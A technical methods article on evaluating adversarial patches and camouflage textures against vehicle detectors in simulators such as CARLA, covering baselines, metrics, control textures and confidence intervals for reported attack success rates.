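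Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models to resist attacks and tested them on an unseen kind of image in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. The robustness carried over, but how well it carried over had little to do with how similar the images looked. Realistic graphics therefore don't guarantee that a robustness result from the simulator will hold for photographs.

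### A test that could decide the question

A direct test compares the same victim before and after adaptation. The tester optimises one pattern against the original victim and another against the adapted one, with the same method and number of steps. Both victims then process the same clean frames and the same attacked frames for each pattern. To keep the difficulty equal, the tester calculates the conditional success rate only on frames where both victims detect the clean car. The result is a small table, here with invented figures:

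| | Success against the original victim | Success against the fine-tuned victim |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern optimised against the original | 60% | 30% |
| Pattern optimised against the fine-tuned victim | 25% | 60% |

In this example, the two victims are equally vulnerable to patterns designed for them, but the patterns transfer poorly. A paper with results for only the fine-tuned victim would report 60%, although its pattern hides the car from the original victim in only 25% of the frames. If all four figures were close to 60%, fine-tuning would have left the relevant weaknesses in place, and the adapted victim would be a good substitute for the original.

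Two further controls would make the comparison more reliable. Training involves chance, so the tester should repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds. The tester should also fine-tune a copy of the original model on more photographs for the same number of steps. If that copy changes as much as the simulator-trained one, the change comes from the additional training rather than the simulator.

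These runs show whether adaptation matters inside the simulator. To find out which victim better predicts results on the road, the tester also has to photograph both patterns with a real camera and run the original victim on the photographs.

Researchers already make similar tables for different detectors. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) used photographs to test 280 patches on 28 models and compared the relative mAP. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for one driving model before and after adaptation to a simulator.

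The closest evidence comes from the overhead detectors of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues. They tested the photograph-trained and synthetic-trained versions on the same scenes from Blender, a 3D graphics program. Neither version had trained on Blender images. The table gives averages over the three detectors, calculated from the figures in the supplement. AP drops are in percentage points.

| | Trained on photographs | Trained on synthetic images |
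|---|---|---|
| Clean AP on Blender images | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| AP drop, adversarial texture in any colours | 75 | 63 |
| AP drop, adversarial texture in a fixed set of colours | 81 | 48 |
| AP drop, adversarial texture in a few optimised colours | 63 | 65 |
| AP drop, random texture | 37 | 14 |

The two groups of detectors had almost the same clean baselines but responded differently to the adversarial textures. Of the twelve textures, the one in fixed colours was the most effective against the photograph-trained detectors and the sixth most effective against the other group. The ranks were reversed for the texture in optimised colours. A tester who chose the strongest attack against one group would therefore have chosen a weaker one against the other.

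The synthetic-trained detectors also looked far more robust on images from their own renderer than on images from Blender. The random texture lowered their AP by 0.2 points in their own renderer and 14 in Blender, and the texture in fixed colours lowered it by 8 points in their own renderer and 48 in Blender. A victim may likewise look more robust when tested in the simulator that produced its training images.

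This differs somewhat from the test described above. The two groups of detectors were trained separately, so neither is an adapted version of the other, and all the detectors were tested on a single set of textures. Aerial images are also very different from a driver's view. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that two victims with similar clean scores are interchangeable.

### Choosing an option

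The choice depends on what the tester wants to know. To measure the risk to a particular detector already in use, the tester should make that detector, unchanged, the main victim, even if many conditions turn out to be indeterminate. An agent built for the simulator is more suitable for studying how an attack spreads through a whole driving system.

Adaptation makes the most sense when the original victim detects too few clean cars to give a useful result and checking the labels and viewpoints has not solved the problem. Recalibration is worth trying before fine-tuning because it takes little effort and cannot teach the network new shapes. If fine-tuning is still necessary, the tester should also run the original victim on the same clean and attacked frames. This requires no new rendering and shows whether the pattern also works on the original victim.

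## Worked example: a detector fine-tuned on CARLA images

Armory is an open-source toolkit for testing how well machine-learning models withstand attacks. It supported GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA (2021), the toolkit drew heavily on an existing library for its attacks and on datasets and test scenarios from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. For street scenes, it provided a victim model, a Faster R-CNN detector fine-tuned on synthetic images from CARLA, along with published scores for the detector with and without an attack.

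The results date from 2022 to 2024, so they are a poor guide to the robustness of current detectors, but the measurement problems are the same today. The original toolkit for running the tests is now meant only for GARD participants, according to a notice on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

### One architecture, several sets of weights

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this victim pretrained on COCO and fine-tuned to detect only vehicles and pedestrians. The January 2022 edition of Armory's *Scenarios* describes a detector that also detects traffic lights. The two versions can't have identical weights, because the extra class requires a larger output layer.

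The street-level and overhead camera tests probably used different weights too. The Armory code has separate training sets for the two kinds of scene. The street-level settings belong to GARD's fifth evaluation and the overhead settings to its sixth and seventh. The weights file that Xu and colleagues downloaded is labelled for the seventh and eighth. Whether the fifth and sixth evaluations shared weights is unclear, so it is safest to treat the victim as a family of similar detectors.

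Their clean baselines vary widely. The table combines the January 2022 figures with Armory's baseline results and a later edition of them, all for the version that uses only colour images:

| Test set | Armory version | Images | Clean mAP | True positive rate | Objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street level, early | 0.14.2 | 3 sets of 10 | 0.38–0.48 | 0.57–0.60 | 36–39% |
| Street level, test | 0.15.4 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 16% |
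| Overhead, test | 0.16.1 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 42% |
| Overhead, development | 0.16.6 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 29% |
| Overhead, development | 0.18.1 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 15% |

Fine-tuning therefore did not produce a perfect baseline. A paper that cites "the Armory detector" needs to specify the version and test set, because the early and later street-level tests may differ in both images and weights. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* lists 30 early test images of 600 × 800 pixels and announces a move to 960 × 1280.

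A second version of the detector, which also receives a depth image, helps to explain the misses on clean images. It missed only 3% of objects in the street-level test set, compared with 16% for the colour-only version. Most of the objects that the colour-only version missed were therefore detectable, so faulty labels can explain few of those misses. Depth made almost no difference on the older overhead sets, where the detector still missed 29% and 39% of objects. This could be because the objects were very small, or because the labels included objects hidden from both the colour and depth cameras, such as those under a roof.

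None of these tables includes results for the original COCO detector on the same frames or for the fine-tuned detector on photographs. Readers therefore can't tell from them how much fine-tuning improved the baseline or how many of the remaining misses come from rendering.

### Several success rates for one attack

Each test image contains a green rectangle, and the attack software fills it with an adversarial patch. In the early street-level test set, the rectangle covered at most 1% of the image, so the patch had to affect the detection of objects elsewhere in the scene instead of covering them.

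Armory's *metrics package*, which documents the toolkit's successor, defines the rates using only boxes with a confidence score above 0.5. A labelled object is a true positive if one of these boxes overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5 and has the right class. It is misclassified if the overlapping box has the wrong class, and has disappeared if no box overlaps it enough. A hallucination is a box that doesn't overlap any labelled object enough. These thresholds are the successor's defaults, and the older tables may have used others.

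The next table covers two methods of optimising the patch on the 20 street-level test images. The first three rows give the published scores, and the last four are calculated from them.

| Measure | Adversarial Patch | Robust DPatch |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, clean → attacked | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| True positive rate, clean → attacked | 0.82 → 0.57 | 0.82 → 0.65 |
| False boxes per image, clean → attacked | 4.1 → 42.6 | 4.1 → 4.8 |
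| Relative drop in mAP | 52% | 9% |
| Relative drop in true positive rate | 30% | 21% |
| Absolute drop in true positive rate | 25 points | 17 points |
| Raw miss rate | 43% | 35% |

A paper on the Adversarial Patch attack could thus report 25, 30, 43 or 52 as its headline figure without an arithmetic error. The raw miss rate of 43% includes the 18% of objects that the detector failed to identify correctly on clean frames. The tables don't give the conditional success rate, but it must lie between 30% and 52% if it weights the objects the same way.

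The raw miss rate also doesn't show a difference between the older overhead sets. Under the Adversarial Patch attack, the true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.19 on the development set and from 0.55 to 0.19 on the test set. The raw miss rate was therefore 81% on both, but the relative drops were 72% and 65%.

The same problem affects comparisons of defences. Armory's baseline defence compresses each image as a JPEG before detection, which lowers the clean true positive rate on the street-level test set from 0.82 to 0.75. Under Robust DPatch, the detector finds 60% of objects with the defence and 65% without it. The raw miss rate is higher with the defence (40% against 35%), but the relative drop in true positive rate is almost the same (20% against 21%). The defence mostly lowered the clean rate and changed the attack's effect little.

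### False boxes and mAP

Adversarial Patch looks almost six times as strong as Robust DPatch when measured by relative drop in mAP, but only about one and a half times as strong when measured by true positives. Most of that difference comes from false positives, which Adversarial Patch increased tenfold, while Robust DPatch added fewer than one per image.

False boxes can lower AP even if the detector still finds every object it found before. Suppose a scene has ten cars, and the detector finds eight of them with no false boxes, giving an AP of 0.80. An attack then adds eight false boxes that score higher than all the correct ones. When the ranked list reaches the eighth correct box, only half of its 16 boxes are correct, so AP falls to 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, although recall is still 0.80. If the false boxes had scored lower than the correct ones, AP would not have changed.

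Nearly the same thing happened in Armory's later overhead tests. On one set of 25 images, Robust DPatch lowered mAP by 57%, from 0.74 to 0.32, but lowered the true positive rate by only 2.5%, from 0.80 to 0.78. False boxes rose from 3.6 to 30.3 per image. In the January 2022 results, a medium-sized patch halved mAP from 0.48 to 0.24 while the true positive rate rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61, although that set had only ten images.

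In the street-level result for Robust DPatch, by contrast, true positives fell by a larger proportion than mAP, probably because some correct boxes fell below the decision threshold but still counted in the AP calculation. The two metrics are also averaged differently. According to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, the toolkit calculates the true positive rate for each image and then averages across images, so a nearly empty street counts as much as a crowded one, but it calculates mAP over the whole set.

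The true positive rate is the better measure for an attack meant to hide a car. False boxes still matter for safety, since a car might brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, but they are a different failure from a missed car. Reporting the two separately lets readers see which one the attack caused.

False boxes can lower even the true positive rate. Armory's detector uses the Faster R-CNN from the torchvision library, which by default returns at most 100 boxes per image. In one of the later overhead tests, Adversarial Patch produced an average of 100.0 false boxes per image, and the true positive rate fell from 0.80 to zero. The false boxes had probably filled the output and pushed out the correct ones, so the detector may still have given the real cars a score above 0.5. A tester can check this by raising the limit and rerunning the clean and attacked frames.

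### Intel's rebuilt overhead scenes

Armory pastes its patches into finished images and corrects them for the scene's colours. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with a patch rendered by CARLA itself. A patch pasted without colour correction had no shadow even on a shaded pavement, and a corrected patch still had visible flaws. The rendered patch received the same light, shadows and reflections as its surroundings.

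Xu and colleagues wanted rendered patches for GARD's seventh evaluation, but the released images lacked the simulator data needed to reproduce them, so they rebuilt all 20 scenes in CARLA. To optimise a patch, they rendered it in the simulator and ran the detector on the result. The engine can't calculate how each patch pixel affects the final image, so they used a simple perspective transformation to estimate which changes to the patch would worsen detection.

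The patch started as a piece of city art from CARLA's library, with a limit on how far any colour value could move from the original. A limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, gives a patch that looks almost the same as the artwork. The evaluation uses AP50 (average precision at an IoU of 0.5) and error counts from a diagnostic tool called TIDE. "Missed" objects have no matching box, and "background" errors are boxes where there is no object.

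| Patch | AP50 | Missed objects | Background errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.81% | 303 | 10 |
| Plain green screen | 44.74% | 302 | 10 |
| City art, unaltered | 43.29% | 306 | 15 |
| City art, limit of 2 | 33.20% | 342 | 44 |
| City art, limit of 4 | 17.12% | 391 | 86 |
| City art, limit of 8 | 4.22% | 436 | 110 |
| Adversarial, no limit | 0.00% | 476 | 157 |

The unaltered artwork is the right baseline for the limited attacks because it occupies the same place and looks nearly the same. At a limit of 8, AP50 fell 90% from its clean value. The number of missed objects rose by 130, from 306 to 436. Counting all 436 misses as successes would more than triple the attack's apparent effect.

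Xu and colleagues also tested an unlimited patch optimised without their rendering method. It lowered AP50 only to 38.73%, about 13% below the green-screen value in relative terms. With the same optimiser, number of steps and learning rate, Armory's pasted patches had lowered mAP from 0.78 to 0.01 on its 20 overhead development images. The scenes and scoring may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the success rate of pasted patches is a poor predictor of the success rate of rendered ones.

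### How many objects did the attack hide?

The 130 additional misses can't be turned into a success rate without the total number of labelled objects, which Xu and colleagues don't give. The strongest attack left 476 objects undetected, so there were at least that many. The table shows what three possible totals would imply for the attack with a limit of 8:

| Total objects | Missed when clean | Missed under attack | Net share of clean detections lost |
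|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | 64% | 92% | 76% |
| 540 | 57% | 81% | 56% |
| 700 | 44% | 62% | 33% |

The lowest total is unlikely. AP can't exceed recall, so a clean AP50 of 43.29% implies an average recall of at least 43% over the two classes. If recall was similar for vehicles and pedestrians, the 306 misses were at most 57% of all objects, so there were at least about 540 objects. The attack would then have removed no more than 56% of the clean detections, much less than the 90% fall in AP50. False boxes probably account for much of the difference, as they did in Armory's tests.

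### Why the clean scores differ

The clean AP50 of about 45% is far below the 78% that Armory reports for its later overhead development set. That set also has 20 images and is probably the one that Xu and colleagues rebuilt. The patch area can't be the cause of the low score, because AP50 was almost the same with no patch, with a green screen and with the artwork.

The scenes may be one cause. Xu and colleagues call their dataset "similar" to the GARD one, and small changes in camera or traffic positions could make objects harder to detect. But the error counts also suggest a difference in the labels or the scoring. On Armory's images, the detector missed 15% of objects without an attack. At that rate, the 303 misses in the rebuilt scenes would imply about 2,000 vehicles and pedestrians in 20 images, or 100 in each.

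The number of false boxes also differs. Armory counted 6.2 per clean image, or 124 in total, while Xu and colleagues found 10 background errors and 10 badly placed boxes with the green screen. Xu and colleagues don't state their confidence cut-off, but one stricter than Armory's would produce more misses and fewer false boxes, and would also lower AP.

More complete labels would have the same effect. If the rebuilt scenes include labels for distant cars that Armory left unlabeled, the detector would miss many of them, and some boxes that Armory counted as false would become correct. The metric is also uncertain, since Armory offers both an ordinary mAP and a TIDE version, and its results table isn't labeled with the one used.

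The published figures can't be used to tell which of these explanations is right, but a short experiment could settle it. The weights file is public, so a tester could run the detector on Armory's original clean images and on the rebuilt ones, then score both sets of predictions with both programs at the same confidence cut-off. If the detector scored about 0.78 on the original images and about 0.45 on the rebuilt ones with either program, the cause would be the scenes or their labels. If the score changed with the program, the cause would be the scoring.

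## Adding control textures

An adversarial texture covers a car in paint that probably didn't appear on cars in the victim model's training data, and arranges that paint in a pattern optimised to lower the model's detection scores. Comparing the textured car with the same car in its original paint measures the combined effect of the unfamiliar paint and the optimised pattern. To separate the two effects, the tester repeats the scene with a control texture on the same surface, using a non-adversarial pattern such as plain paint or random noise.

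In the CARLA test by Wu, Ning and colleagues, random mosaics lowered the detection rate by 34 points. Searching for a better mosaic lowered it by another 18, for a total drop of 52.

Domain shift probably makes the problem worse. A detector that already struggles with rendered frames may recognise a car in ordinary paint but lose it under any unfamiliar pattern, and the clean detection rate does not show this. In the Blender tests by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, photograph-trained detectors lost more AP than synthetic-trained ones to the adversarial texture in any colours, but they also lost far more to a random texture. Subtracting the random-texture loss reverses the order, leaving a loss of 38 points for the photograph-trained detectors and 49 for the synthetic-trained ones.

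Covering part of an object can also help the detector. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, photographed a green vase behind printed patches and included a plain square of white paper as a control. With the vase at its closest position under an LED bulb, YOLOv2 detected it in none of 500 frames without a patch and in all 500 with the white square. Across 20 combinations of distance, position and lighting, however, the white paper lowered the detection rate by an average of 24 points. One of the three optimised patches lowered it by only 14 points, less than the blank paper did, so without the control this patch would have looked like a weak success.

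### Subtracting the control

The effect attributable to optimisation is a simple difference:

attributable effect = performance with the control texture − performance with the adversarial texture

Performance can be recall, AP or any other measure for which higher is better. The full drop from the clean value then splits into two parts:

clean − adversarial = (clean − control) + (control − adversarial)

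*RefCloth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this split for simulated robot arms that work over an adversarial tablecloth. On one set of long tasks, the robot-control model π0 succeeded in 79% of runs without a cloth, 43% with a plain cloth and 2% with the adversarial one. The plain cloth therefore accounts for 36 of the 77 points lost and the adversarial pattern for 41. Random patterns of similar contrast lowered success to 24% on average. With those as the control, the adversarial pattern accounts for 22 points.

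The split can also reverse a ranking. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares three patch positions and includes a random patch for each. The table gives mAP in per cent for patches optimised without simulated weather. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Patch position | Clean | Random patch | Optimised patch | Full drop | Attributable effect |
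|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.22 | 20.01 | 5.98 | 50.2 | 14.0 |
| On the ground, three sides | 56.22 | 27.28 | 7.46 | 48.8 | 19.8 |
| On the ground, two sides | 56.22 | 39.65 | 10.85 | 45.4 | 28.8 |

The roof patch has the largest full drop and the smallest attributable effect. The paper concludes that optimisation, not occlusion or placement, caused most of the damage, but the random roof patch accounts for 36 of the 50 mAP points lost. The conclusion fits the detector's objectness scores better, which the optimised roof patch lowered by 73% on average and the random one by 29%.

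The reversal is partly an artefact of subtraction, because the random roof patch left only 20 points for the optimised patch to remove. Dividing the attributable effect by the control value gives 70% for the roof and 73% for each ground position, so optimisation helped about equally in all three positions.

With matched frames, the tester can instead calculate the conditional success rate over the frames in which the victim detects the target under the control, as Liang and colleagues do with their grey patch. This also avoids penalising precise detectors. Liang and colleagues explain that a tight box loses overlap when a patch covers the middle of a person, whereas a loose box may still pass the IoU cut-off.

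Neither version works when the control brings performance close to zero. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, took a patch optimised to hide people and tested it on 20 classes of object. For aeroplanes, a plain grey patch lowered AP from 77.5 to 3.0, and the optimised patch lowered it to 2.0. The attributable effect is one point, but it could not have exceeded three, so the result is almost no evidence of how much the pattern matters. For televisions, AP fell from 75.4 to 61.8 with the grey patch and to 12.4 with the optimised one, a clear effect of 49 points.

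The control value also changes with the scene, so a control result from one scene can't serve for another. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) optimises the layout of coloured cells on the clothes of rendered people. Its controls are random layouts of the same colours. With one urban palette, AP was 0.65 for the control and 0.29 for the optimised pattern. Against different backgrounds, the values rose to 0.88 and 0.40. The effect attributable to the optimised layout therefore grew from 0.36 to 0.48, although the higher AP under attack would, on its own, suggest a weaker attack.

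### Published camouflage in ALLUDE

Phute and colleagues tested three published vehicle camouflages (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA) on an Audi E-Tron model, using DETR, a transformer-based detector. They also tested the car's stock paint, a random-noise texture and a texture they had optimised against DETR. For the weather tests, they kept a raised camera still for 48 frames. The table gives the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 and averages of the nine values.

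| Weather | Stock paint | Random noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE's texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
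| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At night, every texture except the stock paint lowers mAP to 0.00. Compared with the stock paint alone, each camouflage would seem to be a perfect attack, but random noise does just as well, so none of the night results can be attributed to optimisation. At clear noon, mAP is 1.00 with random noise and 0.00 with RAUCA, so the full difference of 1.00 can be attributed to optimisation.

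Phute and colleagues describe the suppression by RAUCA and by their own texture as weather-invariant. DETR did miss the car in all nine settings, but in five the noise alone left an mAP of 0.10 or less, so the evidence that these two patterns work comes from the other four.

CAMOU does slightly worse than noise on average, 0.49 against 0.42. The whole difference comes from heavy fog, where DETR misses the car with noise but detects the one with CAMOU. In the other eight settings CAMOU equals or slightly beats noise, averaging 0.43 against 0.47. These results are therefore not good evidence that CAMOU's optimisation helps against DETR, but they don't establish that CAMOU is worse than noise either.

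CAMOU was optimised against Mask R-CNN, and FCA and RAUCA against YOLOv3, so none of the three was optimised against the detector used here. The renderer may also matter. *ACTIVE* (2023) reports that FCA evaded YOLOv3 in its original rendering pipeline, but that YOLOv3 detected the car with a high score after a full transfer to Unreal Engine 4. FCA's 1.00 at clear noon may have a similar cause.

The noise control matters just as much when the camera moves. On a flyover at clear noon, mAP was 0.89 with stock paint, 0.64 with noise and 0.78 with ALLUDE's texture. ALLUDE's texture appears to lower mAP by 0.11 when compared with stock paint, but mAP was 0.14 higher than with noise. On a tight orbit, mAP was also higher with ALLUDE's texture (0.76) than with noise (0.70). Phute and colleagues had optimised the texture only for the raised camera at clear noon, so poor results from other angles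 are unsurprising. RAUCA was the only texture that lowered mAP more than noise did on all four other camera paths, although the difference on the flyover was only 0.09.

### The perfect stock-paint column

The stock-paint column is 1.00 in all weather conditions because Phute and colleagues used DETR's detections on the stock car as the ground truth. If DETR had found the car in only 10 of the 48 foggy frames, the other 38 would have no ground-truth box, and the mAP would still be 1.00. Boxes that covered only half the car would also count as perfect.

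The column therefore doesn't show how much difficulty DETR had before anyone repainted the car. At night, DETR may have detected the stock car with a score of 0.99 or one just above the threshold, and the table would look the same. Knowing these scores would help explain why noise was enough to hide the car. The values of 0.89 on the flyover and 0.94 on the tight orbit are also hard to reconcile with this ground truth, which should give 1.00 there too.

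All these figures come from one car and one detector, and the fixed camera makes each weather setting close to a single view. This is probably why so many values are exactly 0.00 or 1.00. Phute and colleagues also test only one noise texture. They present it as a bound on what "any non-trivial texture" would do, but a single sample can't establish a bound. Another noise pattern might have left the car visible at night or hidden it at noon.

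A similar doubt applies to ALLUDE's 40 successes in 86 conditions, which Phute and colleagues counted without a control. Each optimisation started from random noise, so scoring the starting texture would provide a control for every condition with almost no extra work.

### What each kind of control rules out

Controls differ in how much they share with the adversarial texture, so each one tests a different explanation for the lost detections.

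| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Plain paint | Recolouring or covering the surface is enough |
| Random noise | Any busy pattern is enough |
| Ordinary picture or standard camouflage | Any structured image is enough |
| Shuffled or inverted adversarial texture | The colours and fine detail are enough in any arrangement |

If the adversarial texture clearly beats a control, the tester can reject that row's explanation. Noise is the most common control for camouflage, but it may be too easy to beat. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, noise lowered AP less than any other control on all eight detectors in the main comparison. On YOLOv2, the AP for people was 63.6 without a patch, 52.0 with noise, 48.0 with plain grey, 43.4 with part of a Seurat painting and 10.7 with the optimised patch. The group chose the painting because it looked like their optimised patch. The attributable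 effect is 41 points with noise as the control and 33 with the painting.

An ordinary picture can do more damage than an optimised attack. In *Detect and Suppress* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded in 46.8% of runs under an optimised attack, but in only 30.4% when the patch showed an ordinary picture of a robot gripper. The picture probably misled the model because grippers matter to its task. For a vehicle, a standard military pattern is a sensible equivalent, and *TACO* (2024) includes one in its tests on trucks. *MVPatch* (2023) uses a picture of a sunflower, flat grey and noise as controls.

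Plain colours are not always harmless. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) compares optimised patches with noise, plain black and a sign outside the model's label set. As the patches became smaller, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always had success rates below 10%, but black still succeeded more often in some attacks. A tester who can run only two controls should probably use plain paint and noise, because they fail in different ways.

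The control that most closely matches an adversarial texture is a rearranged copy of it. Wu, Lim and colleagues held one of their printed patches upside down. It performed poorly, which suggested that the detectors were responding to the specific pattern. Cutting the texture into tiles and shuffling them destroys more of the layout but adds artificial edges. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) checks whether such edges affect the result by drawing the tile borders over the unshuffled image. A tester can do the same with the adversarial texture. If the texture still works with the borders drawn on but fails when shuffled, the layout matters.

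The shuffled texture shouldn't be the only control, however, because the optimiser usually sets the colours as well as their arrangement. Shuffling may therefore preserve part of the attack, and subtracting the shuffled result would then understate the effect of optimisation. The Voronoi patterns are an exception because their palette is fixed in advance. Repainting the optimised Voronoi layouts in another palette brought AP back to about the level of the random layouts, so that attack depended on both the layout and the original colours.

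### Rendering and comparing the controls

The control frames should differ from the attacked ones only in the texture. They need the same car, painted area, camera pose, lighting, traffic and random seed, as in CARLA-GEAR's matching test sets. Without the same seed, raindrops would also fall in different places.

Noise should match the adversarial texture in contrast and grain. If every texture pixel is coloured at random, the noise blurs into a nearly uniform grey at a distance, and the control looks like plain paint. Liu, Li and colleagues matched three random cloths to their adversarial one in overall contrast, largest colour change and variation between neighbouring pixels. π0's average success rate was 56% with these cloths and 62.5% with a random cloth of lower contrast, so using the lower-contrast cloth as the control would have inflated the attributable effect by 6.5 points.

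The tester should also export the stock paint and re-import it by the same route as the adversarial texture, because the conversion itself can change the car's appearance. Liu, Li and colleagues ran this check on a published attack that recolours a bowl. π0 succeeded in 148 of 160 runs with the original bowl, 154 with the bowl re-exported without an attack, and 151 with the adversarial version, so the attack had practically no effect. A similar check would be useful in ALLUDE, where the published textures needed a new mapping onto the car's body.

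One random texture isn't enough as a control. Suppose, using invented figures, that recall is 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.40 with five random textures, and 0.35 with the adversarial texture. The mean attributable effect is 0.31, but it ranges from 0.05 to 0.45 depending on the control, and one random texture is almost as effective as the attack. The tester should report the mean, the range and the number of control textures. Both *RefCloth* and the Voronoi paper use three, which is a bare minimum.

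More control textures also make it easier to rule out luck. If an adversarial texture were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 6 chance of beating all five controls, but only a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of beating all 20. The optimised texture's effect also varies between optimisation runs. When Liu, Li and colleagues repeated their optimisation with four seeds, the drop relative to the plain cloth ranged from 32 to 45.5 points on a second model, π0.5.

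For each control, the tester can then count the frames in which only the adversarial texture hides the car and the frames in which only the control does. In one comparison by Liu, Li and colleagues, 23 runs failed only with the adversarial cloth and 2 failed only with the random cloth, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The same counts would be weaker evidence in a camouflage test because neighbouring frames look alike.

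If mAP is already very low with the control texture, an attack can barely lower it further, so the result should be reported as "not measurable" rather than as an effect of zero. The tester can set a minimum control mAP in advance. With a minimum of 0.5, four of ALLUDE's nine weather settings remain: clear noon, light rain, light fog and medium fog. The average attributable effect across them is 0.88 for RAUCA, 0.37 for FCA and 0.03 for CAMOU. To measure the other five, the tester could move the camera closer or repaint a smaller part of the car until the victim again detects the car with the control texture.

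## Reporting a new result and judging a published one

To interpret a simulator success rate, a reader needs the clean detection rate, the threshold, the controls and the underlying counts. A tester who has saved the victim model's predictions can put all of these into one short table. The same table works as a checklist for published results, which usually include only some of the rows.

### A minimum baseline report

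In this invented example, a tester evaluates a camouflage on one car model in CARLA. The tester uses ten locations, with five weather settings and eight camera angles at each, for a total of 400 views, and renders each view with the stock paint, the camouflage and every control texture.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Victim weights and training data | Detectors with the same name can have different weights | Public COCO weights, exact file named |
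| Adaptation | An adapted victim is a different model | None |
| Clean detection rate, photographs | Shows how often the victim misses real cars | 368 of 400 matched photographs (92%) |
| Clean detection rate, rendered frames | Sets the baseline for the attack | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Decision threshold | Changes every rate in this table | 0.5, fixed in advance on other photographs |
| Clean score distribution | Shows how many detections are fragile | 72 of the 300 detections score below 0.73 (24%), against 33 of 368 in photographs (9%) |
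| Indeterminate conditions | The attack has nothing to hide there | 6 of 50 combinations of location and weather |
| Control textures | Separate the optimised pattern from repainting in general | Detection rate of 70% with grey paint and 61% on average with five noise textures (range 54–66%) |
| Paired counts | Allow readers to apply any formula | 120 kept, 180 lost, 12 gained, 88 never detected |
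| Conditional success rate with interval | Gives the main result and its uncertainty | 180/300 = 60%, 95% interval about 43–77% |

The score of 0.73 in the sixth row corresponds to a margin of 1 in log-odds above the threshold.

The paired counts give the other measures too. The victim detects the camouflaged car in 132 of 400 frames (33%), so the raw success rate is 67%, the relative drop is 56% and the absolute drop is 42 points. Noise alone accounts for 14 of the 42 points. Even without camouflage, the victim scores 17 points lower on rendered frames than on photographs, and more of its detections are fragile, so the 60% may well be too high for the same detector on a real street.

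A fair summary would be: "In CARLA, an unmodified COCO detector found the car in stock paint in 300 frames, and the camouflage hid it in 180 of them (60%). The detection rate was 75% with stock paint, 61% with random noise, and 33% with the camouflage." The claim "The attack achieves a 67% success rate against autonomous vehicles" uses the same data, but it counts as successes the 88 cars that the detector never found, and nobody tested the attack on autonomous vehicles.

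If the tester has no matched photographs, the row should stay in the table with the entry "not measured". If the row is left out, readers could easily assume that the victim model was fine.

### Intervals for clustered frames

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error assumes that the outcomes of different frames are independent. For 180 successes in 300 frames, it gives 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 5.5 percentage points. But frames from neighbouring camera angles share the same wall behind the car and the same shadow across its door, so their outcomes are not independent. Rendering the car at every degree instead of every 45 degrees would produce 45 times as many frames and a much narrower margin, but hardly any new information.

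The breakdown by location shows how strong this effect is in the invented test:

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected when clean | 38 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Lost under attack | 8 | 30 | 12 | 29 | 14 | 27 | 9 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| Conditional success rate | 21% | 83% | 34% | 85% | 42% | 84% | 30% | 86% | 75% | 90% |

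The camouflage works very well at six locations and rather badly at four. The overall 60% therefore depends on which locations the tester chose, and the interval should reflect that.

The tester can compute the interval by resampling scenes, also called a cluster bootstrap. The tester draws ten locations at random from the ten, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester includes all of a location's frames each time it is drawn, then divides the total number of lost frames by the total number of clean detections. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting rates is the interval, which here runs from about 43% to 77%.

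A formula provides a quick check. If r is the overall rate and k the number of locations,

standard error = √( k/(k − 1) × Σ(lost − r × detected)² ) / total detected

where the sum runs over the locations. In the example this gives √(10/9 × 693.8)/300 = 0.093. With only ten locations, the multiplier should be 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives 60% ± 21 points. The bootstrap interval is a little narrower, and it tends to be too narrow when there are few scenes. Either way, the 300 frames are worth about as much as 28 independent ones. More camera angles would barely change that number, but more locations would.

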